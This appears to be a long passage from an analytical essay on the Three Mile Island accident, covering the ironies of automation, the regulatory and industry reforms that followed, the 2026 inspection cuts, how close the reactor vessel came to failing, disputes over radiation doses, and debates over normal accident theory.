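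Four years after the accident, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them still leaves them the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support in doing them.

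Automation also makes those jobs harder. Skills fade when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may no longer be good at running it by hand. When something goes wrong, running the plant takes more skill than usual because it is behaving oddly. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

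Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and too many flashing lights confuse people. A computer that controls well can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

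Written procedures do not solve this, because they cannot cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Simulators can prepare operators for rare events, but not for faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The plants that run best may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at handling faults.

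Her short paper argues from other people's studies and explains only part of what happened at Three Mile Island. The crew were alert and began acting within seconds, so boredom and rusty manual skills had little to do with the accident. Her points about alarms, procedures and the difficulty of knowing a plant's condition fit much better. She gives the pressurized water reactor as an example of a process that can fail within seconds, so that only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the plant. The first eight seconds at Three Mile Island were that fast, but over the next two hours the crew had time to think and reached the wrong conclusions.

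Some interlocks that stop operators from overriding automatic systems are sensible. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system was right to start the injection pumps, and the crew were wrong to cut them back. But the plant also needed operators who could intervene. People closed the block valve, which no automatic system did, and they found a way to move water through a loop full of hydrogen by trying one strategy after another for most of a day. Within 16 hours, the crew had provided evidence that variation in how people work can be both harmful and necessary. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to the tradition that Bainbridge began, argues that specialists too often treat this variation as a liability, when few of their own solutions would work without it.

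A later article in an engineering journal, also called *Ironies of Automation*, points out that removing the operators would not remove human error. At Three Mile Island, for example, somebody had chosen to connect the relief valve's light to the valve's electric power rather than to the valve itself.

### New procedures, instruments and inspectors

The NRC required utilities to correct many of the faults the inquiries had found. Plants installed instruments that showed the actual position of the relief valve and how far the water was from boiling. Engineers reviewed control rooms for misplaced or confusing controls and added computer displays that grouped the few readings that matter most in an emergency. Utilities also built simulators that copied their own control rooms.

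The procedures changed in a more basic way. The old ones were arranged by type of accident, so operators had to decide what had gone wrong before they knew which one to follow. The Three Mile Island crew misdiagnosed the accident, and everything they did next followed from that mistake. The new procedures start from symptoms. If the water is too close to boiling, operators turn on full injection whether or not they know why, and look for the cause afterwards. Nobody needs to have foreseen the particular combination of failures, so this partly answers Bainbridge's point about unknown faults.

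Each shift also gained a technical adviser, with an engineering education and training in accidents, who tried to work out what the plant was doing while others operated the controls. The role fits what happened at Three Mile Island, where someone from outside the original crew asked the useful question of whether anyone had closed the block valve.

Emergency planning had been weak. The plant's first call to the NRC had reached an answering service. The agency now staffs an operations centre around the clock, and plants must report significant events to it immediately. The NRC reports that utilities test their emergency plans several times a year and that state and local agencies take part in drills. The accident also led the NRC to expand its resident inspector programme, which Congress had authorized in 1977. At least two inspectors now live near each plant and work only there.

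### The industry inspects itself

The utilities themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In 1985 INPO set up an academy that accredits each utility's training programmes. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and circulates their lessons, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

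About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities inspects each plant for a couple of weeks. INPO keeps the findings confidential, which encourages candour, but it grades the plant and reports to the utility's chief executive. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Utilities put up with this because an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

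INPO cannot close a plant, and at the Peach Bottom station, also in Pennsylvania, pressure from other utilities worked much better once the NRC had acted. INPO had criticized the station privately for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that management had to change, and the two most senior executives soon left.

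### How well the reforms worked

American reactors performed much better in the decades after 1979. Around 1980 a typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had less than one. Reactors used to produce less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have, and since about 2000 they have produced around 90 percent. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that this steady improvement proves INPO's "profound impact". But utilities also gained decades of experience and closed some of their worst plants, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

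The NRC's ten-year review of the Kemeny recommendations found that substantial changes had followed. This shows that the agency and the utilities did much of what the commission had asked, but it does not show whether the changes made the plants safer.

No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. The country had fewer than 500 reactor-years of commercial operation before the accident and has had well over 4,000 since, so the one such accident fell in about the first tenth of the record. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had roughly a one in ten chance of falling that early.

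Davis-Besse provides the clearest evidence against complacency. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of its reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and, over several years, eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the primary water at that spot. If it had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident.

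Workers had seen deposits of boric acid on the lid and had not cleaned them all off, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the containment. The staff found other explanations for these signs, as Zewe had for the hot pipe. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. INPO's visiting teams had missed the corrosion, and the NRC had given the plant good performance ratings.

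The failure at Davis-Besse developed slowly, through poor maintenance and a management that put production first, which was closer to what Rogovin had warned about. Simulators, better alarms and symptom-based procedures could not have helped, because nothing had yet gone wrong in the control room. The reforms of 1979 and 1980 dealt best with the kind of accident that had just happened at Three Mile Island.

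### Oversight in 2026

Most of the post-1979 system is still in place, but the NRC is now reducing its inspections. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners voted for changes that, together with others made in 2025 or proposed for security, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites better industry performance, advances in technology, and direction from Congress and the president. The NRC summarizes a May 2025 executive order as telling it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks".

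According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC dropped five of the procedures its resident inspectors follow, saying they had turned up few problems, and moved their most important requirements into other procedures. Inspectors used to aim for a number of checks between the minimum and maximum for each procedure, but since 2025 they have aimed for the minimum.

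Before the vote, CNN saw an internal proposal to cut total inspection hours by 40 percent. The largest cut, 56 percent, would have been to emergency preparedness, which the 1979 accident had greatly changed. An NRC employee objected that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety.

The agency's case for the cuts rests on 25 years of safe operation under its present inspection system, which dates from 2000. Those years include the hole at Davis-Besse. Supporters of the cuts could fairly answer that inspectors missed that hole, so more inspection hours do not guarantee more safety. But a good record under close inspection cannot show how plants will perform with less of it, and Davis-Besse had good ratings in 2001. The NRC's commissioners have told their staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date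 of December 2028, and then to review the agency's agreement with INPO.

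## How close Three Mile Island came to a large release

The President's Commission wanted to know how bad the accident could have been as well as why it happened. It asked, "What if one more thing had gone wrong?" Very little radiation had reached the public, but the plant might still have come close to an accident that would have killed many people.

### The Commission's alternative accidents

The main dangers were that a hydrogen or steam explosion would burst the vessel and the containment, or that molten fuel would melt its way out. The reactor could not have exploded like a nuclear bomb. The Commission considered several variations on the actual sequence of events and asked how much radioactive material would have escaped in each. It was most concerned about iodine, which the thyroid absorbs.

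Some of the alternative scenarios, such as the one in which the operators did not interfere with the injection pumps, ended better than the real accident. In several others, more iodine escaped, though not enough to endanger the public. Two or three were much harder to calculate because they led to further melting in the hottest parts of the core.

The Commission therefore also analyzed a complete meltdown. In this sequence the fuel melts, falls to the bottom of the reactor vessel, melts through the steel and drops to the containment floor, where enough water has collected to cover it and carry away some of the heat. Operators must then keep removing decay heat for many months. The Commission found that even in this case the containment and the hard rock beneath it would very probably have prevented a large release.

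The Commission admitted that this finding was at the limits of engineering knowledge, because the best calculations of how molten fuel, concrete, steel and water interact were uncertain. It had not considered mistakes the operators might make during or after the melting, which is a large omission given what they had already done. The finding applied only to this plant, with its particular design and bedrock. The Commission had examined only a limited number of alternative scenarios, so it accepted that someone else might think of a plausible one with a worse outcome.

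Rogovin's inquiry for the NRC estimated that if nobody had closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., a substantial amount of the fuel would have begun to melt within 30 to 60 minutes, and that the authorities would have had to evacuate thousands of people, at least as a precaution. Like the Commission, it thought the containment would most likely have survived.

Both inquiries took the view that the plant had avoided a meltdown. The Commission accepted that some fuel might have reached its melting point, but it found no evidence that core material hot enough to melt steel had touched the reactor vessel.

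### What the crews found inside the vessel

In 1979 nobody could look into the reactor, so engineers had to infer its condition from measurements taken outside it. Most believed the accident had damaged the cladding but largely spared the fuel pellets. *Three Mile Island: New Findings 15 Years After the Accident*, by two NRC officials (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994), describes how this view was overturned. About four years after the accident, engineers learned of a 9.3-cubic-metre hole where the top of the core had been.

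By 1987 investigators knew that at least 45 percent of the core, or 62 tonnes, had melted. About 19 tonnes of it had flowed to the bottom of the vessel. Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) repeat these figures in a review and add that about half of the material at the bottom had set into a solid layer, with loose rubble on top. In the middle of the core, the molten fuel had hardened into a mass that cleanup crews had to break up with a drill.

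The investigators worked out what had happened from the position of the debris. As the core dried out, its upper part crumbled into a heap, and a pool of molten fuel formed beneath it inside a solid crust. When the operators turned up the injection pumps at about 7:20, the crust kept the water out. The pool continued to grow until about 7:45, when the crust broke at the side and molten material poured down to the bottom of the vessel. Rogovin had expected large-scale melting by about 7:20 if the block valve stayed open, but it happened on roughly that schedule with the valve closed.

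### Why the steel held

These discoveries raised the question of how close the vessel itself had come to failing. In 1988 eleven countries agreed to fund a project to find out. It cost $9 million, about half of which was spent on cutting samples out of the vessel.

The plant's owner could give the team only 30 days. Technicians stood on a shielded platform 40 feet above the bottom of the vessel and cut through steel under water, taking care not to weaken the vessel seriously. In the first half of that time they recovered nothing. In February 1990 they brought up 15 pieces of steel, two guide tubes, and 14 of the nozzles through which instruments entered the vessel from below.

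Heat changes the grain structure and hardness of steel in known ways, so metallurgists estimated how hot the vessel had been by comparing samples from it with similar steel heated to known temperatures for known times. They found that a patch of about 1 metre by 0.8 metres had reached nearly 1,100 °C at the inner surface, perhaps for as long as 30 minutes. This is several hundred degrees below the melting point of steel, but steel that hot has lost most of its strength. Elsewhere the temperature had stayed below 727 °C, the lowest the method could detect, so most of the vessel might have been anywhere between its normal 327 °C and 727 °C.

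The uncertainty matters because hot metal under load slowly stretches until it tears, a process called creep. The project's calculations showed that the hot patch would probably not have broken the vessel by itself, as long as the steel around it stayed fairly cool. But samples of the debris suggested that the debris had cooled slowly, over many hours. When the analysts assumed slow cooling, their model predicted that the whole bottom of the vessel would heat up and fail within two hours of the molten fuel's arrival. In the model, the vessel failed when the operators raised the pressure again, a little over five hours after the reactor shut down.

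Since the vessel did not fail, something was missing from the model. Samples from the hot patch showed that it had cooled by 10 to 100 °C a minute, and other evidence suggested that the whole bottom of the vessel had cooled before the pressure rose. The analysts' best explanation was that water ran down a narrow gap between the debris and the steel, boiled, and escaped as steam through cracks in the debris. Even a small gap would have provided enough cooling. An earlier layer of debris had probably also insulated most of the steel, leaving the hot patch where the layer was thin.

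The severe-accident computer models of the time did not include this kind of cooling, and the project never managed to quantify how much strength the vessel had left.

The engineers of 1979 had therefore underestimated both the damage to the fuel and the strength of the steel vessel. The first two steps of the Commission's meltdown sequence had taken place, since fuel had melted and fallen to the bottom of the vessel, but the third had not. Rubin and Beckjord call the vessel "a previously unrecognized defense in depth", meaning an extra barrier that nobody had counted on. That description is fair for this accident, but the barrier depended on water reaching the debris and on the steel cooling before the pressure rose. A plant that lost its water supply could not rely on it.

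Unit 2 had been in commercial operation for only three months, but later calculations suggest that its new fuel did little to prevent a worse accident. Fuel near the end of its life would have given off less than 20 percent more decay heat during the first 16 hours, too little to change the result much. The difference is small because most of the heat in those hours comes from short-lived fission products, which build up soon after a reactor starts running. The Commission had also found, to its surprise, that the age of the fuel made no difference in its worst cases. At Davis-Besse, the low power had protected the core far more than the newness of the fuel.

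### Radiation doses and cancer

The Commission estimated that between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive gas escaped, mostly xenon. A curie is the amount of a substance in which 37 billion atoms decay every second. Xenon does not react chemically and hardly stays in the body, so a curie of xenon does much less harm than a curie of iodine. Only 13 to 17 curies of iodine escaped, out of tens of millions in the core.

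Later researchers usually give radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv), each equal to 100 millirem. Much of this literature uses an estimate of about 1 mSv a year for natural background radiation. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* puts the average dose to residents within 80 kilometres of the plant at 0.015 mSv and the highest at 0.85 mSv. The most exposed emergency worker received 40 mSv.

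To explain what such small doses mean, the Commission used an example in which the accident would cause 0.7 extra cancer deaths. About two million people lived within 50 miles, and the figure comes from adding up a tiny extra risk for each of them, on average about one in three million. Nobody can suffer seven-tenths of a death, so the number has to be read as an average. When many people each run a very small, independent risk, the chance of exactly *k* deaths follows the Poisson distribution:

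P(k) = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^k / k!

This gives about a 50 percent chance that nobody dies, a 35 percent chance that one person does and a 12 percent chance that two do. The chance of five or more deaths is less than one in a thousand.

Such an effect would be too small to detect. The Commission expected about 325,000 of the same two million people to eventually die of cancer unrelated to the plant, and it thought the real number might be 1,000 higher or lower. In a Poisson distribution, the typical random variation is the square root of the average, here about 570, so a difference of 1,000 would not be remarkable. Even ten extra deaths, more than any of the Commission's estimates, would be indistinguishable from that variation.

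The Commission concluded that the accident's main health effect was severe but short-lived mental distress, worst among people living within five miles and families with preschool children. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, a review of research on the three accidents, likewise notes that no one reported direct health problems from the radiation at Three Mile Island.

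### The dispute over the doses

Some later studies found more cancer near the plant. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* mentions small increases in the risk of lung cancer and leukaemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected in the counties studied, but describes a direct link between the thyroid cancers and the accident as uncertain.

How to interpret such findings depends on the doses. *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* points out that one study of cancer around the plant assumed an average dose of 0.1 to 0.25 mSv within five miles. On the risk estimates of the time, this would have raised cancer rates by less than 0.05 percent, or one extra case for every 2,000 that would have occurred anyway. Researchers who treat that dose as settled have to attribute any measurable increase to something else, so the study could not have counted as evidence that the accident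 caused cancer, whatever it found.

The criticism is sound, but only evidence about the doses themselves could show that they were higher. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* argues for exposures of nearly 1,000 mSv, more than a thousand times the highest official figure for a resident. Biodosimetry means estimating a person's dose from biological signs such as damaged chromosomes. The article also cites hundreds of residents who described reddened skin, hair loss, nausea and vomiting, and it cites researchers who matched more than a dozen verified reports of medical effects to the weather at the plant at the time.

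Doses that high would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Standard estimates put the added risk of fatal cancer from 1,000 mSv at around 5 percent, so if 10,000 people had received that dose, about 500 would die as a result. That many deaths should be detectable in the population near the plant. The statistics cannot rule out every individual case, because they might not show the effect on a few dozen people caught in a narrow plume. But nausea is about the only reported symptom that radiation typically causes at 1,000 mSv. Hair loss and reddened skin usually require two or three times that dose.

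Others dispute the size of the release. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, said at a fortieth-anniversary event that up to 100 million curies of gas had escaped (NIRS, 2019), about eight times the Commission's upper estimate and forty times its lower one. Multiplying the highest official dose by forty gives about 35 mSv. A dose that high would mean the authorities had seriously underestimated exposure, but it would still be far below 1,000 mSv. The official account of very low doses is still much better supported, though the cancer studies are weaker evidence for it than they may seem.

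### The cost

The Commission estimated the direct cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion even if Unit 2 could run again, with replacement electricity the largest share. Unit 2 never ran again. Marsh puts the cost of the accident at $973 million, but that matches the usual figure for the cleanup alone, so it leaves out the replacement power and the lost reactor.

### Luck and design

The containment was designed to withstand the steam from a broken main pipe, which also made it strong enough to survive the hydrogen burn. The burn produced 28 psi, less than half of the design pressure. The result might have been different at some other American pressurized water reactors, whose containments relied on stored ice to condense steam and were designed for only about 12 to 15 psi, although such buildings can usually withstand much more than their design pressure.

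Most of the iodine left the molten fuel, but little escaped from the plant, largely because it dissolved in the water inside and stayed there. The reactor vessel seems to have survived because of cracks and a gap in the debris, which was further from anything designers had planned.

The crew were also fortunate that the accident began with a fault in the feedwater system and left them with electricity, working pumps and plenty of water. They could recover once they chose to use them. In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost most of its electric power after a tsunami, and three of its cores melted and released far more radioactive material than Three Mile Island did.

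Most of the gas that escaped from Three Mile Island left the containment building in reactor water that the operators were sending through the let-down pipe to the auxiliary building. The crew had stopped the containment's sump pumps less than an hour and a half before the fuel cladding began to burst. If the pumps had still been running, they could have carried much more radioactive water out of the building, even though its walls were intact.

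## Normal accident theory and its critics

In 1979 Kemeny's commission asked Charles Perrow, an organizational sociologist at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, to help with its inquiry. He had never thought about industrial accidents before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He wrote a background paper for the commission and developed its argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and weapons. Perrow thought the commission's reforms were useful but minor, because he believed no change in training or management could have removed the real cause.

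### Perrow's argument

Babcock & Wilcox described Three Mile Island as an accident with one equipment failure, the relief valve, which the operators could have dealt with by following the correct procedure. Perrow observed that companies like this kind of explanation, because it lets them fix one thing and carry on. His own explanation, put together from the article and the book, goes like this:

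1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.
4. Extra safeguards cannot remove the danger, because they are also parts that can fail and interact.
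5. Therefore a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it.

Perrow called this a normal accident, or a system accident. "Normal" means the risk is built into the system, though the accidents may still be rare. A *Book Review* written for a university course quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He contrasted system accidents with component failure accidents, in which the damage follows a path the designers anticipated. He thought component failure accidents were much more common and mostly preventable.

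Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* quotes an example from the book in which an airliner's coffee maker unexpectedly affected the landing flaps. A bundle of wires had chafed behind the coffee maker. One wire shorted to it, and the extra current burned the insulation off several others. A circuit breaker that should have cut the power did not, and no warning lights came on. The crew put out the fire, but it reignited twice. They had to land overweight, without flaps or reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

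Perrow charted systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. The table gives an example from each corner of the chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Post office | University |

Linear interactions follow an expected and visible order. If a sorting machine in a post office breaks down, letters pile up behind it, and the staff can see why and sort them by hand. In a nuclear plant, one fault in the steam generators disrupts both the turbine and the cooling, and operators have to infer some of the information they need most. Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear weapons in the same quarter of his chart as nuclear plants.

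Perrow also argued that society should abandon or redesign any system in which a normal accident could kill hundreds of people at once, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons among those to abandon. That conclusion depends on a further premise about how much risk is acceptable, so a reader could accept the whole theory and still want to keep the reactors. Perrow himself later moved partway toward that position, telling IEEE Spectrum at 81 that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought and that global warming now frightened him more.

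### When safeguards add to the danger

The clearest case of a safeguard causing an accident is the 1966 partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, which used liquid sodium as its coolant. An advisory safety committee had insisted on adding a zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. The flowing sodium tore the sheet loose, and it blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, but he used it to show how a safety device can introduce a new way to fail.

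Safeguards also change how people behave. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its managers knew that cold weather might stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. They launched partly because there was a second seal, but both failed in the cold. Perrow accepted that backups and good equipment prevent many accidents. He claimed only that each addition gives the remaining failures more ways to combine.

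Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is complex, the operators closest to a fault are often the only people who can make sense of it, so they need the freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organization could combine central control with that freedom.

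Three Mile Island illustrates the dangers of both local discretion and decisions made from a distance. On Wednesday, operators at the plant used their discretion to cut back the injection pumps. On Friday, the NRC's distant headquarters recommended an evacuation because of a misread measurement.

### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

Perrow counted four failures, all present within the first 13 seconds: the stopped feedwater pumps, the closed valves on the emergency pumps' pipes, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light on the control panel. Metropolitan Edison had installed the light as a safeguard after the same valve failed earlier. Perrow argued that the crew could easily have handled any one of these failures by itself, but that together they produced readings nobody could interpret.

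He probably overstated the role of the closed valves, which the President's Commission thought did not significantly affect the outcome. The important interaction was among the stuck valve, the light and the pressurizer gauge, which together hid the leak.

This account explains several facts better than "operator error" does. The crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake when they saw the same combination of readings. A Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed the operators admitted that the instruments had given "a mysterious performance". At Three Mile Island, people in the control room dismissed both the pressure spike from the hydrogen burn and the highest core temperatures as instrument faults. Some instruments really were faulty, so this was not a foolish guess.

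Perrow also objected to the way investigators identify errors, because accident reports never include operators who break a procedure and get a good result. A member of the President's Commission pointed out that the crew had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before they could know that doing so was wrong. Essex Corporation consultants working for the NRC attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, procedures and training.

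The theory fits the timing less well. Perrow had good evidence of tight coupling in the first few minutes, because a Babcock & Wilcox steam generator could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 for the boiling water designs he cited. But the crew then had more than an hour and a half before the core began to overheat. That was enough time, but they did not understand what was happening, so complexity explains much more of this accident than coupling does.

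Perrow also wrote that the accident "was not a preventable one", which goes further than his evidence allows. A clear instruction to leave the pumps alone might have prevented it. He replied that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant, which he did not name, and that the authorities then moved back towards the old ones. This shows how hard it is to write a rule that works for every leak, but a rule that failed at another plant could still have been the right one for Three Mile Island.

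### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study dangerous operations that hardly ever went wrong. The psychologist Karl Weick later joined them. As Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* explains, the group did its field research in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A major failure at any of these organizations would do more harm than the lesson was worth, so the organizations could not learn by trial and error. The researchers called them high-reliability organizations.

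The researchers found that these organizations treat small faults as signs of larger ones, train constantly and give safety the same priority as performance. They also use extensive redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer oversees them. The researchers also described how these organizations resolve Perrow's conflict over control. Authority follows the normal chain of command during routine work and moves to the people with the relevant knowledge when work is not routine, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing.

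An obvious objection is that the group mostly studied systems that Perrow's theory does not cover. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow makes the same point, which supports his theory. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can also delay or divert its planes. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

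Diablo Canyon is a better counterexample, since it belongs in the same corner of the chart as Three Mile Island. But its two reactors had run for only about a dozen reactor-years when La Porte and Consolini published their findings in 1991. Even if such reactors suffered severe core damage once every 500 reactor-years, a plant would have about a 98 percent chance of avoiding it in its first dozen. A good record that short is very weak evidence that the staff's habits had made the plant safe.

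Researchers cannot learn what makes an organization safe by studying only safe ones, because unsafe ones may have the same habits. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at a damaged plant without checking whether other plants have them too. According to Bourrier (2011), however, the Berkeley group chose its organizations in advance using strict criteria and meant the idea to apply to very few cases.

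### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability researchers. The military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. If the military had made itself safe, the records should show safeguards stopping errors early and people learning from those errors.

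Sagan instead found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring made it sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. A system for protecting the bases had nearly put nuclear weapons in the air for no reason. Someone prevented it by improvising, driving a car towards the runway and signalling to the pilots to stop.

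Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory described these events better, and he added two reasons why organizations fail to learn. People have limited time and attention, so they miss connections between events. Groups within an organization also protect their own interests, for example by hiding mistakes or drawing lessons that suit them. Perrow welcomed both additions and used Sagan's findings as his main reply to high-reliability research.

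The evidence is less decisive than Perrow suggests. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that a reader could take the same near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what stopped each event. At Volk Field, a car on the airfield stopped the event. No one had planned it as a safeguard, so the case supports Sagan, but it does not show how often planned safeguards worked without leaving a dramatic record.

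### Hopkins and the missed warnings

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, attacked the theory through its main example. His *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with one based on management failures. If people in the industry had known about the hazard and passed the information on, the accident would not have been the surprise that made it "normal" in Perrow's sense.

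There was already plenty of information to pass on before the accident at Three Mile Island. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) lists the accident as an "exact replica" of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. Babcock & Wilcox had not answered its own engineer's memo about the Ohio event. More recently, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the hazards in several disasters, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon".

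Perrow had anticipated this objection in 1981. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could tell in advance which of them described the next accident. The manager who failed to act on the memo said his office had more urgent work, and Perrow believed him. Perrow thought investigators would always find an ignored warning if they looked for one after an accident. He also doubted that connecting every plant more closely would help, since each would be overwhelmed by the others' reports.

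Perrow's own figures weaken this defence. He counted at least 11 earlier failures of the same kind of relief valve at other plants, and one at Unit 2. Anyone could have predicted from that record that the valve would stick again. Once it did, the position of the leak made the pressurizer level misleading, as engineers had already worked out. Hopkins better explains why this particular accident happened when it did.

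He has not shown that good management could prevent every accident of this kind, and Perrow's argument did not assume that the management was good. Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company "did not appear to have tried very hard" to prevent accidents. He worried that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. That may be true, but an accident at a badly run plant is not evidence for it.

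In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that the theory covers only a tiny share of accidents, uses vague concepts and offers little help to policymakers. He also argues that Sagan's additions replace the theory they are supposed to extend. If an accident happened because a group hid its mistakes, the cause lies in the organization, not in the structure of the technology. As a remedy, Hopkins prefers a "safety case", in which a company must systematically identify a plant's hazards and explain to a regulator how it will control them before the plant may operate. This makes the company look for warnings before an accident, but it can only deal with hazards that somebody thinks of.

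### Leveson: accidents without failures

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin when something fails. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because of a signal that the landing legs normally produced as they unfolded. The software registered this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all did what their specifications required.

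Reliability and safety are different. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. Backup components protect against random breakdowns, but they cannot correct a design in which working parts interact badly.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst using her method first identifies the losses to avoid and the limits that must hold to avoid them, then works out who or what keeps the system within each limit and what information they have. At Three Mile Island, the essential limit was that water must cover the core. The operators controlled the water supply, but they judged the level in the core from the pressurizer gauge, which was working correctly and measured a different part of the system.

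The same approach helps to decide when people should be free to use their own judgment. Leveson and colleagues note that a sailor on an aircraft carrier has authority only to stop a landing, which is almost always safe and doesn't require understanding the whole operation. At Three Mile Island, the crew could cut back the injection pumps, which reduced safety, without knowing the state of the core. The NRC's April 1979 instruction on when to stop the pumps took into account the difference between these two kinds of action.

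Leveson's main disagreement with Perrow is about design. He treats the coupling in nuclear power as inherent in the technology, but engineers choose much of it. They can remove a hazard, simplify a process or give operators more time without adding complexity. This is a strong reply to the claim that every safety measure creates new dangers. It is less fair to Perrow's position as a whole, since he also recommended looser designs and mentioned Canadian reactors that were reportedly more forgiving and less efficient. Both think safety often requires giving up some efficiency. Leveson is more confident that engineers can find a good compromise, while Perrow doubts that the people who profit from a system will pay for it.

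### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow gave long lists of features that make a system complex or tightly coupled, but no way to score them. He admitted in a footnote to the book that he might have judged some systems partly by how many accidents they had. If so, his chart could not be evidence that complexity causes accidents. He wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" until researchers tested the scheme on new systems with stricter definitions.

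Leveson and colleagues object that the chart also gives wrong predictions. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner and have very few accidents, while mining is lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. They add that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents although manufacturing is in the safest corner. This last example is mistaken, because Perrow placed chemical plants separately, near nuclear plants. He also expected ordinary component failures in mining, so its accident record does not refute him. His theory is about one kind of accident, and a count of all accidents cannot test it. Aircraft are a problem for the theory, though he could answer that the industry has gradually loosened its coupling.

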